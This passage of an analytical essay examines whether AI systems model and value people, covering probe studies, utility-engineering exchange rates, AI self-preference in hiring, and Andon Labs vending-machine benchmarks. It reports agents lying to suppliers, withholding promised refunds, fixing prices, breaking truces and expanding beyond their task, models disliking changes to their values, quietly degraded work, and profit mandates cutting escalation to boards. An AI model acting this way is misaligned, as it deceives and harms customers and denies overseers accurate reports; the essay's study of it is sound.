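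Richens and colleagues trained agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. But the researchers could still recover a model of the world from the agents with a low average error, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The original theorem assumes that the agent can see everything relevant and doesn't randomise its actions. The first assumption is a serious limit here because people hide much of what they think. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. It shows that acting randomly doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment, although the model we recover from the agent will be less accurate. The result also applies to agents that can achieve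 fewer goals than the original theorem required.

Both results still assume that any state can eventually be reached from any other. This is reasonable for repeated sales to the same customers, but not for killing one of them. The theorems are therefore better evidence of what an agent must know about everyday dealings with people than of what it must know about irreversible harm.

### Predicting people without representing minds

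A world model can be accurate without representing people as people. If a shop's model has only the states "sale" and "no sale", it can give exactly the right probability of a sale without representing what customers believe or want. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a drawer will open. The model can ignore the drawer's texture but has to track whether a latch might be holding it shut. A shop's model could likewise ignore nearly everything about customers except what affects their purchases.

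Sometimes people change what they buy because of what they believe. Suppose sales of bottled water triple. A trustworthy announcement could end the rush if people are responding to a false rumour that the taps will run dry, but not if they are buying water because the weather is very hot. A system that has seen many similar cases might learn what to do from records of sales, weather and announcements. But if the rumour is of a new kind, a system that can work out what people believe, and what would change their minds, has a large advantage.

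A general model of beliefs and wants lets a very capable networked AI predict customers, voters, employees and regulators without learning a separate rule for every situation. This is probably the best reason to expect such an AI to be aware of people in the full sense, at least while their choices affect its results. But this is an argument about efficiency, and none of these theorems proves that the AI's model must take this form.

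### When people matter less

A network with a narrower purpose might model people only if this improved its results enough to be worthwhile. Suppose the demand for its products is the sum of a part that depends on people and an independent part that depends on machines. Then

variance of demand = variance due to people + variance due to machines

If people cause 70 per cent of the variance in the network's forecast errors, a perfect model of them can remove that share. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so a typical error of 100 units falls to about 55. If people cause only 1 per cent of the variance, the same error falls to 99.5.

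Suppose forecast errors cost the network $1 million a year, in proportion to their variance. A perfect model of people is then worth $700,000 a year in the first case and $10,000 in the second. If the model costs $50,000 a year to run, the network would save money by dropping it once people cause less than 5 per cent of the variance. So if machines come to do most of the buying, as in Alexander's ascended economy, the network's awareness of people might fade without anyone deciding to ignore them.

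But the economy might also grow. If forecast errors cost a network a hundred times as much, $100 million a year, people's 1 per cent share would be worth $1 million, more than the $700,000 their 70 per cent share was worth before. Running the model would probably become cheaper too, and a superintelligence might be able to model people at almost no cost. Awareness of people therefore seems more likely to fade in a component that someone retrains for a single forecast than in a large network as a whole.

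Daily demand is also a poor measure of how much people matter to a network. People might cause almost none of the variation in its sales and still be able to cut off its electricity. A network that planned ahead would have good reason to understand the engineers and officials who could do this, even if it ignored shoppers.

The variance also leaves out people's steady needs. If a million people each buy one loaf of bread every day, they add nothing to the variance, so a forecasting program can replace them with the number 1,000,000. The program will predict their demand perfectly until something changes, but have no information about what would happen to them if the bread supply stopped.

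### Language models and their users

Unlike pricing programs, language models learn from an enormous amount of writing by and about people. To find out what a model represents about its user, researchers often train a probe, a simple program that tries to predict something from the model's internal activity. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a version of Meta's Llama 2. They built a dashboard that showed users what the chatbot seemed to assume about them and let them change it. They compared the dashboard to early petrol gauges, which were useful even though their readings swung when the car moved.

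The probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on short sequences of words or characters from the same conversations, without using the model's internal activity, and it scored 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the user's traits, so both methods could pick up the same obvious clues. Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

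He suggests measuring how much a probe adds to what the text already reveals:

share of possible improvement = (probe's score − text's score) ÷ (highest possible score − text's score)

If a classifier scores 95 per cent from the text alone and the probe scores 96, the probe has achieved only a fifth of the possible improvement. The same measure supports another well-known finding, that language models represent whether a statement is true. A classifier that learned from the wording of number comparisons scored 49 per cent on Spanish–English translations, which is no better than guessing. Probes trained on the same comparisons scored 97 per cent on the translations, or 94 per cent of the possible improvement. So some internal representations pass Garg's test, and the user's traits might also pass it in conversations where the text doesn't reveal them.

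Results from less revealing conversations are mixed. For *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to guess users' traits from their conversations. They scored it with F1, which combines how many members of a group the model finds with how often it is right when it names that group:

| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the largest group |
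|---|---|---|
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |

Kimi beat the simple guess only on the user's gender and English proficiency. The researchers also trained probes on two smaller models, one from Google and one from Meta. The probes for Google's model beat simple guesses on most traits, but their F1 scores, averaged equally over the groups, were generally below 0.3 out of 1. A model may therefore carry some information about who it is talking to, but far less than the role-plays suggested.

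The other traces people leave can reveal more than their conversations. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports a test in which models tried to infer people's traits from the advertisements they had seen online. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got the person's education right 51 per cent of the time and their employment 53 per cent, while human judges averaged 34 and 38 per cent. Given a person's whole advertisement history, its guess at their age was off by less than one age bracket on average. A networked AI would have access to many more traces like these. But the researchers asked Gemini to make these guesses, and a model might not make them while doing something else.

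Even when a probe finds information about a user, the model may not be using it. A better test is to change the internal activity that carries the information and see whether the model behaves differently. Arora, Wu and colleagues did this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), using a model asked to name the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small groups of neurons for the step from the city to its state, and could change the answer by altering those neurons. A similar experiment could test whether a sales agent's representation of a customer's income affects the price it offers.

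The kind of awareness of people that matters here also requires more than knowing their age or income. Psychologists often test whether someone can represent another person's beliefs by telling a story in which those beliefs are false. Suppose Anna leaves a kettle in her trolley, and an assistant puts it back on the shelf while she isn't looking. A system that correctly predicts Anna will look in the trolley may be representing her belief, or it may have seen many similar stories. Garg's precaution would help here too, because a high score is weak evidence that the model represents beliefs if a simple classifier can get the answer from the wording.

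### A social network for AI agents

Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit, except that AI agents write the posts and comments while people mainly watch. It let researchers see what agents write when they mostly address one another. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, analysed the site's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments.

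The agents mentioned people quite often. The phrase "my human" appeared in about 9.4 per cent of messages, usually meaning the person an agent worked for. Holtz thinks the phrase became a norm on the site. He also found that, excluding duplicates, 37.6 per cent of messages contained at least one word about relations with humans. His list of such words includes "user", "friend" and "partner", so some of these messages may have been about software users or other agents.

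The agents had little real conversation. The first comment typically arrived within 24 seconds of a post, but 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply. When one agent replied to another, there was about a 20 per cent chance that the other had ever replied to it, compared with 30 to 70 per cent on some human social networks. Threads never went more than five levels deep, while discussions on Reddit often reach ten or more.

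Exact duplicates made up 34.1 per cent of the messages, and seven texts accounted for 16.1 per cent. One of the most common texts advertised a cryptocurrency named after the American president. The count of "my human" seems to include duplicates, so a single text that contained the phrase and appeared 2,000 times would supply about a sixth of all its uses.

Holtz couldn't verify that the agents were acting on their own. People or simple bots may have written some of the messages, and the cryptocurrency advertisements suggest that somebody hoped to make money from them. The site was also only a few days old, and more than half of the posts came on a single day when attention surged. Its agents may have behaved differently once the novelty wore off.

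The phrase "my human" doesn't show that the agents were thinking about particular people. An agent could copy it from other posts or from its instructions and know nothing about its owner. Another agent might have a detailed record of its owner's health and plans but never mention them in public. The phrase is also weak evidence of concern, because understanding people doesn't guarantee caring about them.

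We can learn even less from Moltbook about whether the agents formed a network that was aware of people. Agents can read a comment without replying to it, so information about people may have spread further than the shallow threads suggest. But Holtz found no sustained exchange in which agents built a shared picture of someone, and he didn't test whether anything they wrote about people changed what other agents did.

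A more direct test would follow one fact about a person through a working network. Researchers could tell a shop's chatbot that a customer is allergic to nuts, then see whether the agents that choose substitutes for out-of-stock items avoid nuts for her. They could repeat the test with a fact that has no effect on sales, such as her loneliness. If the allergy reached the other agents and the loneliness didn't, the network would be representing her only as far as its task required.

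## Whether present models value people when made to choose

A network could pass on everything it knew about a customer and still give her welfare no weight. To find out how much weight a language model gives to people, researchers usually describe two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and ask which the model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. After thousands of these questions, they look for a single scale of value that would explain the answers.

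### From choices to exchange rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, treat the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] ÷ √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)])

where Φ turns the gap between the two means into a probability. If the number under the square root is 1, a gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 0.5 gives 69 per cent and a gap of 1 gives 84 per cent.

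Suppose a model compares saving 10 people in the north of a country, 100 people in the north, and 10 people in the south. It picks 100 northerners over 10 northerners 84 per cent of the time, and 10 southerners over 10 northerners 69 per cent of the time. These answers fix the scale:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| 10 northerners saved | 0 |
| 10 southerners saved | 0.5 |
| 100 northerners saved | 1 |

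The scale predicts that the model will pick 100 northerners over 10 southerners 69 per cent of the time. If it does roughly that, its preferences are coherent. But no scale could fit a model that usually picked 10 northerners over 10 southerners, 10 southerners over 100 northerners, and 100 northerners over 10 northerners, because those preferences go in a circle.

To get an exchange rate, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve for each group of people:

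U(*N*) = *a* × ln *N* + *b*

where *N* is the number saved. In the example, utility rises by 1 when the number of northerners goes up tenfold, so it rises by 0.5 when the number goes up by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Saving 10 southerners is therefore worth as much as saving 32 northerners.

Nobody asked this model to let three northerners die to save one southerner. The rate also depends on how strongly the model responds to the number of lives at stake. If it had picked 100 northerners over 10 only 69 per cent of the time, the same mild preference for southerners would have produced a rate of 10 to 1. A model may therefore show an extreme exchange rate because it hardly reacts to the number of lives, rather than because it values one group far above another.

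### Unequal lives

Mazeika and colleagues had more than twenty models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, choose among 500 outcomes. Larger models made choices that better fit a single scale of utility, and the largest had circular preferences less than 1 per cent of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

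The exchange rates attracted the most attention. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. GPT-4o might deny preferring one nationality to another if asked outright.

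Larger models tended to dislike outcomes in which their values changed. This looks a little like Bostrom's expectation that intelligent agents will try to keep their goals, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it doesn't show present models resisting such changes. Larger models also came to dislike outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

The models don't seem indifferent to people, since an indifferent system would have no reason to rank any of these lives above nothing. But if the ranking guided the models' actions, it might still be very bad for the people at the bottom.

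### Asking the question differently

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about lives in the same countries but let it answer "No preference", which it did in every comparison. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared. Other models also give neutral answers when allowed to. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they preferred both options equally or that it depended, and these answers made up 48 to 100 per cent of stated preferences, depending on the model.

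The two results for GPT-4o are compatible. A shopper who thinks two brands of tea are equally good may still pick the same one most days. The forced choices may likewise have revealed a preference only strong enough to break a tie. But the neutral answer may be no more revealing than the forced choices, because a chatbot that has learned to say that all lives are equal can say so whatever its other answers imply.

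Wording matters as well. The original question asked which of two states of the world the model would prefer, and didn't say that choosing one group meant the other would die. GPT-4o could have taken it as a question about which piece of news would be more welcome. One critic reran the experiment so that each option stated who would be saved *and* who would die:

| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Wording that states who dies |
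|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but most of the inequality disappeared. Mazeika replied that he had meant to compare states of the world, and added that exchange rates also move much closer to 1 when a model can reason before it answers. The rankings hardly changed when his team tested them in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels and in the middle of long software tasks. So the order seems fairly robust, but the size of the gaps depends on how the question is worded. The critic's wording is probably closer to the decisions that matter, because an AI that had to share out scarce medicine would be deciding who went without.

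The critic also doubted that GPT-4o was selfish. In a small test, the related model GPT-4o mini valued healthy years for "you" more than healthy years for "you (an AI assistant)". It may have been answering as the person such a question would normally address.

Newer models show the same pattern as those in the original study. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, the blogger Arctotherium reran the test on newer models and found only one that was roughly egalitarian across race and sex. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Their fitted scales correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices they had held back for testing. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a plain summary of their work, reports that the models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from western Europe, and atheists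 and Muslims far above Christians. They also ranked more lives above fewer, and human lives above animal ones.

### Whether the rankings move anything

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They told each model that it was entering a competition, for instance to write the best essay on bicycle lanes, and that if it won, a sponsor would pay for something such as saving 60 giant pandas. The prize came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other models, which were not told the prizes, then judged the entries in pairs. The tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese.

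| What differed between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked prize instead of a low-ranked one | 51% |
| A plea for great effort instead of none | 77% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" instead of "a skilled essayist" | 61% |
| A harmful prize instead of no prize | 41% |

The 51 per cent is no different from chance. Even with a thousand human lives at stake, the models did no better work than with nothing at stake. They could have done better, since telling them to try harder improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

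The models may have recognized that the competition was invented, but harmful prizes in the same sort of prompt did change their work, and the models seldom showed suspicion when they reasoned aloud. A more serious gap is that nobody ran the test on people. A professional translator might do equally good work whether her fee went to pandas or to cockroaches, and that wouldn't show that she had no preference.

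In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five leading models ranked 72 donation recipients, then had a simulated user ask where to give money. The correlation between each model's ranking and its advice was at least 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models also refused more often to give advice involving recipients they ranked low. On reading questions where correct answers would earn money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. On longer tasks involving tools, the ranking made no detectable difference.

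The match between ranking and advice is less striking than it looks, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. But a networked AI might answer such questions millions of times a day, so a bias in its answers could affect where a great deal of money goes, even if it never affected how hard the AI worked.

Economists use a simpler test of whether a model gives weight to others, the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split money with another, who has no say. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), at the US Federal Reserve, found that most models split the money equally and were more averse to inequality than people were in similar experiments. But when the researchers hid the social context, the models' choices shifted towards getting the most money.

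This effect is worrying for a network. If a chatbot passes only an order total to the component that sets prices, that component doesn't get the social context, even though nobody meant to hide it. The same model could run both components and treat people fairly when it reads about them but not when it gets only numbers.

### A preference for machine-written text

A model can also disadvantage people without comparing their lives. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from studies of job discrimination, in which researchers send employers applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. They gave models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a choice between two products or two academic papers, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently tended to choose the item described by a language model.

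Search Engine Journal's *AI Systems Often Prefer AI-Written Content, Study Finds* reports that the models liked machine-written product descriptions more than people did. The machine-written text might be better, but quality alone doesn't explain the difference if human readers are the right judges of a product description. The pattern also appeared with summaries of papers and films.

The bias can be large in hiring. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang, tested models that screen résumés. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), the models preferred résumés they had written themselves to ones written by people or other models, even when the researchers controlled for quality. The bias against human-written résumés ranged from 68 to 88 per cent across the major models.

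In a network, even a modest bias could build up. Suppose an application has to pass three AI screens, and each lets through 60 per cent of machine-written applications and 40 per cent of equally good human-written ones. If the screens judge independently, about 22 per cent of the machine-written applications and about 6 per cent of the human-written ones get through all three. If the screens were copies of one model, they would tend to agree, so the later ones would add less to the gap.

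This is not evidence that models favour AIs over people as such. A model may prefer a familiar style regardless of who wrote it, and a person who used a chatbot to write her résumé would benefit too. Laurito and his co-authors warn of a "gate tax", in which people have to pay for AI help to get past AI gatekeepers. People who can't pay, or don't know that they need to, would lose out.

### Training a model to care

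Some developers are trying to make models care about people. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document used in training that mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways instead of listing rules. Anthropic hopes that Claude will care about the people it deals with and others whom its actions affect. But it also wants Claude to generally put human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgement when the two conflict, because training may have given Claude flawed values without anyone noticing. Anthropic therefore doesn't rely on training having made Claude care about people.

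Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, proposed in 2025 that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. He argued that a mother and her baby are the best example we have of a more intelligent being letting a less intelligent one control it. But parents often overrule their children for the children's own good. In Carlsmith's terms, a maternal AI would care about people's welfare but might give little weight to their wishes. The proposal also doesn't explain how to train such an instinct, which evolution gave to mothers.

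Training can change what a model says it prefers without making its answers more likely to follow those preferences. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, using a language model to play Americans with profiles drawn from census data, and trained a small Llama model to match the assembly's choices. On new questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73 to 91 per cent. However, its answers to open questions matched its own highest-ranked option 30 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent before training.

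Zhou and Ackerman's results with harmful prizes hint that training can affect the quality of a model's work. They chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, such as research on weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. Some models refused to take part, and those that went ahead wrote worse entries on average. Quality fell most in summaries of grant proposals, where judges preferred the version written for a harmful prize only 30 per cent of the time. The models' untrained preferences between nationalities had no such effect.

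A model that avoids helping a weapons programme is doing what a concerned person might do. But the drop in quality might also have occurred because alarming words in the prompt made the models more cautious and less fluent. If the models were holding back on purpose, they did so without telling the user. That is a poor way to act on trained concern, because an AI that quietly does worse work whenever it disapproves would be hard to correct when its disapproval was mistaken.

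### Concern or prediction

Chatbots are usually kind to the people who use them. This may be because they care about those people, or because they have become very good at predicting what a caring person would say. The evidence so far fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broad sample of Americans, and asked which life they would want for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The stories differed in things such as income, working conditions and length of life, none of which GPT-5.4 has, so its answers are most likely good guesses about people.

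*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a test of whether models copy preferences they have only read about. The researchers invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told models that the two were worth exactly the same but that people preferred Tenits. They then offered a choice between a guaranteed number of Tenits and an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. Since the gamble is always worth 10, a model that takes 8 Tenits instead, for example, is giving up money for a preference it has no reason to share, unless it is averse to risk. The researchers included an offer of only 5 Tenits to check for risk aversion.

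Zhou and Ackerman conclude that we should assume models have no desires until there is evidence that they do. That is reasonable for the rankings they tested but goes too far as a conclusion about concern in general. They didn't test the most advanced models, and writing a better essay for a charity is only one of many ways a model might show concern. The slight kindness Christiano describes would be especially easy to miss, because by definition it gives way as soon as anything else is at stake.

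However, kindness that a model learned by prediction can still be real. Children learn much of theirs by imitation. If a system reliably acted for people's welfare in every situation, it would make little practical difference whether it cared about them or was predicting what a kind agent would do. The difference would matter when the usual cues were missing, because a system that relied on prediction might then stop acting kindly. Those cues are likely to be missing often in a network whose parts mostly exchange figures and short instructions.

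Concern would be the better explanation if a model spared people harm when its instructions didn't mention them, gave up some of its assigned goal to do so, and tried another way to protect them when the first failed. It should also do this in situations that human writing hardly covers, and whichever character it had been told to play. If the kindness depended on cues in the text, prediction would be the better explanation. For example, a model might protect a tenant who writes like a worried parent but evict the same tenant when she appears as a row in a spreadsheet, even though it could easily work out that the row represents a person.

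Researchers could also alter the activity inside the model that represents how badly someone will be hurt, as Arora and colleagues did for cities and states, and see whether the model's decision changes. They would have to do this without changing whatever represents what a kind person would say next. The two may overlap too much to change separately if the model learned about both from the same writing.

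## What happens to people's interests when AIs are told to make money

A model that ranks outcomes for a researcher can favour people without giving anything up, but an agent that runs a shop can't, because a refund that helps a customer lowers the profit its owner asked for. Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run businesses and reports what they do, has followed this conflict since 2025 in simulations and real shops.

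### A simulated year of selling snacks

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has one simulated year to make money. It finds wholesalers online, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend partly on price, season and weather. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge or go bankrupt, and unhappy customers can write in at any time to demand refunds.

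Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. According to Gay Pages SA's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the instructions also include the words "do whatever it takes". Andon Labs doesn't mention reputation among the influences on sales, so refusing a refund may not reduce later sales the way it might in a real shop.

These agents read customers' complaints, work out what the customers are upset about and write back. Alibaba's stock-ordering network does none of this, because shoppers appear in its data only as units of demand. So if a vending agent treats a customer badly, it probably noticed her but gave her interests too little weight.

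Vending-Bench Arena adds competition. Several agents run machines at the same location, and they can email each other, trade and make agreements, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

The first version of the test revealed little about how agents treat people, because many of them could barely stay in business. Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, found that every model had some runs that went wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or fell into what he called "meltdown" loops and rarely recovered. Memory limits didn't seem to be the cause, since the failures had no clear connection with when the model's working memory filled up. Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, was also interested in the test because many dangerous AI scenarios require an AI that can acquire money.

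### From free snacks to withheld refunds

In 2025 the agents mostly erred in the customers' favour. In a small shop at Anthropic's office, Claude managed the stock and prices while people from Andon Labs did the physical work for an hourly fee. Claude was told to make a profit, but staff talked it into discounts and it gave some items away. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, where customers could request new products in a chat channel. The agents running these machines also tended to put pleasing customers ahead of profit.

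The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its offices, with a second agent as chief executive. According to Futurism, the business started with $1,000 and ruined itself by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters had set out to manipulate it, and according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they got it to give away its entire stock.

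Calling this concern for customers would be generous. An agent that gives a games console to whoever argues best benefits persistent people, and it would do nothing for a customer too shy to complain. If every customer speaks up, a habit of agreeing with whoever is speaking could easily be mistaken for kindness.

By February 2026 the agents had become much better at business. Claude Opus 4.6 finished its simulated year with an average of $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that when a customer asked for a refund on an out-of-date Snickers bar, Claude agreed, then reconsidered because "every dollar matters", and never paid. Inc. puts the refund at $3.50 and quotes Andon Labs as finding that Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers and customers and took concerning actions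 more often than earlier models. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the phrase "refund avoidance" when explaining how the model saved money.

The customer with the bad Snickers had already paid, so she no longer had anything the agent wanted. Even under Negishi's market weights, which give wealthier people more weight, her interests would have counted for something while she was still deciding whether to buy.

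### Cartels and broken truces

In the arena, Opus 4.6 also agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water, and sold goods at a markup to competitors that badly needed stock. Agents in this position have an incentive to fix prices, and also to break the agreement, as a made-up example shows. Suppose two vending machines stand side by side, a bottle costs $1 wholesale, and customers buy 40 bottles a day from whichever machine is cheaper, or 20 from each if the prices are equal.

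| Prices | First machine's daily profit | Second machine's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2.50 | $30 | $30 |
| The first cuts its price to $2.30 | $52 | $0 |
| Both charge $1.30 after a price war | $6 | $6 |

Both agents earn more from a cartel than from a price war. Each would earn still more if it secretly undercut the other while the other kept to the agreement. Customers would be better off with a price war, but they aren't included in the agents' emails.

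Later Claude models didn't get steadily better or worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports fewer cartels than with earlier models and none of their deception or power-seeking. But when Opus 4.8 turned down misconduct, it tended to cite the possible consequences, whereas the earlier Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. Honesty motivated by consequences may not last once nobody is checking.

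Claude Fable 5 moved back towards the older behaviour in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs also ran the arena five times with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as its rivals, and every proposal to fix prices came from Fable 5. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

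In a separate set of business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With samples this small, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to form cartels. The emails are further evidence of a difference, though. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and more than twice as large a share of them were about coordination, so it sent at least twelve times as many coordinating emails.

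It didn't profit much from this. Fable 5 came last of the three in the arena, and on its own it earned less than Opus 4.7, the record holder at the time.

Opus 5 took that record in July, with an average of $11,182. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, this is the score for agents running a machine alone, though TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents it as a result of competition. The broken agreements come from the arena, where TechFeed, a Japanese site, counts 11 by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. After dropping one agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 said nothing for a week, while Kimi K3 lost business to cheaper rivals. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business that nobody had asked for, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

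Breaking a promise to a rival can benefit customers, who pay 20 cents less per bottle in the example above when the first machine cheats. Refunds are a better measure of how an agent treats them. Opus 5 paid out $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. If a typical refund was $3.50, Opus 5 gave roughly two refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 187. Opus 5 ignored complaints that deserved a refund, though unlike Opus 4.6, it didn't promise refunds and then withhold them.

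### Honest models and rich ones

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) makes it harder to blame everything on the pursuit of profit, because the agent with the highest balance in the September comparison never lied by the paper's definition. The paper counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

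| Model | Average balance, running alone | What Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
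| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda when it was actually paying $1.35. It had asked for a discount to $1.00 but hadn't received it. The new supplier matched the false price. Another time, Opus 5.5 multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and claimed that its last distributor had charged those lower amounts. Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes that its policy was not to tell suppliers when they had sent a shipment twice.

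All of these agents were trying to maximise a bank balance, yet they behaved very differently. So an economic goal doesn't by itself determine how an agent treats people, and the agent's training must account for much of the difference. Opus 5.5 also shows that a developer can remove one kind of misconduct and leave others in place. I'm cautious about inferring from GPT-6 Astra that honesty is profitable, because Astra may just be a better planner, and a slightly less honest Astra might have made more.

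### Training on approval

The vending agents get their goal from an instruction, but a model can also acquire an economic goal through training, as happened in *Moloch's Bargain*, an October 2025 study by Batu El and James Zou of Stanford. They had two small language models write sales pitches, election speeches and social media posts. Other language models, simulating an audience, picked a version of each text and generated comments explaining the choice. El and Zou then trained the two small models on the winning versions, and in some cases on the comments too.

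The trained models did better with the audience, and they also misled it more often:

| Setting | Gain in success | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

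El and Zou had explicitly told the models to stay truthful, and nobody rewarded a claim for being false. But a pitch that named an attractive material might beat one that didn't, and the audience couldn't check whether the product was made of it.

A small preference of this kind can have a large effect if training repeats it. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's pitches contain an invented claim, and such a pitch beats an honest one 55 per cent of the time. If each round of training teaches the model to invent claims as often as the winning pitches did, the share of pitches with invented claims rises to 10.9 per cent after one round and about 23 per cent after ten. Hidden faults spread in a similar way among Ely and Szentes's self-reproducing machines.

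The figures in the table are relative increases, so the largest may sound more dramatic than it is. If one post in fifty had contained disinformation before training, an increase of 188.6 per cent would bring that to about one in seventeen. The audience was also simulated, and real people might be better or worse at spotting false claims. But developers do train models on what users prefer, so the method is closer to ordinary practice than a simulated year of running a vending business.

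### A profit mandate and the board

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, September 2026) compared the business judgements of eight models with and without a profit mandate, in 3,600 trials. With the mandate, the models were 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss a risk and 13.9 points less likely to recommend taking the matter to the board.

These effects are moderate. In most cases the mandate made no difference, so the models' concern about risk, or whatever produces their cautious advice, mostly survived it. But the mandate had a larger effect on whether the models told the people in charge about a danger, and a board can overrule an agent that plays down a danger only if somebody tells the board about it.

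A drop of this size could compound in a network. Suppose a warning has to pass through three agents before it reaches a person. If each agent passes it on 80 per cent of the time, it gets through 51 per cent of the time. If a profit mandate lowers each agent's rate by 13.9 percentage points, that falls to 29 per cent. As with the résumé screens, the effect would be smaller among copies of one model, because they would tend to agree. Shen and colleagues saw a similar shift in teams of agents even without a new goal.

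### Why the agents did it

Perhaps the profit goal displaced whatever concern the agents had. They may also have been playing the part of ruthless traders, or decided that the customers weren't real. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about a powerful networked AI.

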